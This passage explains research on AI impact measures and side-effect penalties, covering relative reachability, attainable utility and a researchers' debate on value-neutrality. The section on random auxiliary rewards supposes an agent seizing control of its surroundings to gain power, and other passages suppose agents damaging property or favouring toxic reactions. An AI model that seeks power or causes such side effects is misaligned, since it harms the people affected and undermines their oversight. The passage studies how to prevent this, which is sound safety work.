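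If the agent can ask only a few questions, it chooses those that minimize its greatest possible *regret*, meaning how much better it might have done by asking something else. Suppose it already has a safe route and can ask about one feature. Permission to dirty the carpet would improve the result by 5, and permission to open the door would improve it by 2. The agent asks about the carpet, because its regret could then be at most 2, whereas if it asked about the door its regret could be as high as 5. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same three researchers, covers the case in which the agent has no safe route yet and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

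These methods determine which of the available features should count, but not how finely to divide them. The robot may need ten answers about scuffs if each of ten floor patches is a separate feature, but only one if the feature is the number of scuffed patches. Zhang and colleagues note that a user might allow the robot to move a box a short distance, or to leave interior doors open only while the exterior doors are closed. They leave these cases out of their main method, which needs a yes or no for each feature.

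Feedback can also reveal effects that the agent's model leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model doesn't cover that effect. The paper proposes learning from user feedback, and also changing the environment so that the agent does less damage.

People can also add information by weighting states or goals. Lindner and colleagues write the attainable-utility difference in a more general form, with a separate weight for each goal. Twenty binary features produce about a million states, too many for people to weight one at a time, but people could weight 30 goals. The designer still has to choose goals that respond to the relevant harms, which Lindner and colleagues regard as an open problem.

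They also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward. Features that are too fine would then cause unnecessary questions rather than an idle agent, but overly coarse ones would still be dangerous, because the agent would never ask about a harm that the features don't capture.

Vaniver, a contributor to the alignment forum LessWrong, has suggested asking people how different two situations are instead of which is better. The answers could supply the distance δ in similarity-based reachability, which the designer would otherwise have to specify. People might find this question easier to answer, but their answers would still reflect their values. For example, someone who says that a broken vase is a much bigger difference than a scuff is considering more than visual differences.

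### Can an impact measure be value-neutral?

In 2019, several alignment researchers debated whether all this human input defeats the purpose of an impact penalty. Daniel Filan argued that a computer doing anything important will change the weather, who meets whom, and eventually which children are born. A useful measure would therefore need to describe the world in nearly the same terms people use to judge it. Filan suspected that getting this description would take about as much human input as *value learning*, in which an AI learns directly what people want. A designer could then use the learned values instead of an impact penalty. Filan called this an impression rather than a settled belief.

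Victoria Krakovna, lead author of the relative reachability paper, agreed that a measure probably can't be both useful and completely value-neutral. But she didn't think it had to be neutral, as long as designing it was easier than value learning. Two examples of easier approaches were Shah and colleagues' method, which learns from the starting state without asking anyone anything, and a broad set of auxiliary rewards covering many things people care about.

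The obstacle described at the start of this section doesn't rule out Krakovna's position, because it applies only to measures with no information about values. There is also good reason to think that a penalty needs less of this information than an objective does. A commenter on one of Turner's posts pointed out that slightly wrong values could be catastrophic as a goal but might do little damage in a set of auxiliary rewards. In the example of the robot whose features record the vase and one scuff, if the designer accidentally gives the vase half its proper weight, the workable range for λ shrinks from 0.4–2 to 0.8–2, and the robot can still cross carefully. If the designer leaves out the vase, no λ works. A penalty can therefore tolerate imprecise weights much better than missing features.

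A flawed penalty can still be worse than none, a concern raised by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, a penalty on the mass of waste can favor a toxic reaction. They also note that a value-neutral penalty would discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost, and conclude that current impact measures still need some notion of value.

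In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner argues that something has a high impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want, and rejects the assumption that impact is a matter of differences between states. One example compares ruining the Earth with rotating a distant part of the universe that nobody can ever reach. Relative reachability assigns the rotation the maximum impact, because the agent can no longer reach any of the states it could have reached before, even though people would care only about the Earth. On Turner's account, an *ontology*, the set of things and categories used to describe the world, only has to represent what somebody cares about. It must contain more than one state, but extra detail beyond that is harmless.

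Turner's theory explains well what people mean by impact, but an agent can't apply it without knowing what they want. Shah pointed out that the theory uses people's true goals, while AUP has to use auxiliary rewards in their place. Filan argued that choosing these rewards amounts to choosing a description of the world.

Krakovna showed how this happens. If an auxiliary reward treats all vases alike, dividing them into blue and green ones doesn't change the penalty. But random rewards will usually give blue and green vases different values, so the penalty will depend on a distinction that may not matter to anyone. Krakovna concluded that the penalty stays the same under finer descriptions only if the designer defines the rewards on the coarsest description that still captures the true reward. This is close to the first criterion above and requires the same information.

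Turner thought random rewards could work for a different reason, which is that power helps with almost any goal. For example, if the auxiliary reward is for seeing blue pixels and someone paints part of a wall yellow, the agent can look elsewhere, so the penalty is small. If the agent seizes control of its surroundings, it can fill its view with blue, so the penalty is large. This is a plausible way to detect gains in power without choosing features carefully, and the success of a single latent value in SafeLife somewhat supports the idea that a crude reward can be enough. But the agent can also look away from a broken vase, so a reward that produces little penalty for the paint will usually produce little for the vase too.

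Part of the disagreement is therefore about which harms to prevent. Turner deliberately avoided vase examples and wanted above all to prevent an AI from catastrophically reducing people's ability to get what they want. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, noted that an AI safe only in this sense would still be unsafe for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better product, where smaller side effects matter. The argument about power is also little help to a designer who wants a robot to protect vases.

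Shah expected a strong conflict between three aims for an impact measure: not depending on human values, preventing every catastrophe, and still letting the agent do useful work. Turner suggested, with low confidence, a similar trade-off in which a designer might achieve only two of three goals, namely an agent with large effects, no ready-made ontology, and few assumptions about values.

Neither of them proved that such a conflict is unavoidable, and the room with the vase shows that whether it arises depends on the job. Under relative reachability, all three aims are compatible if crossing the room takes one or two scuffs, because a workable λ exists, but not if it takes three. As a job requires more permanent but harmless changes, the designer has to know more about what people value.
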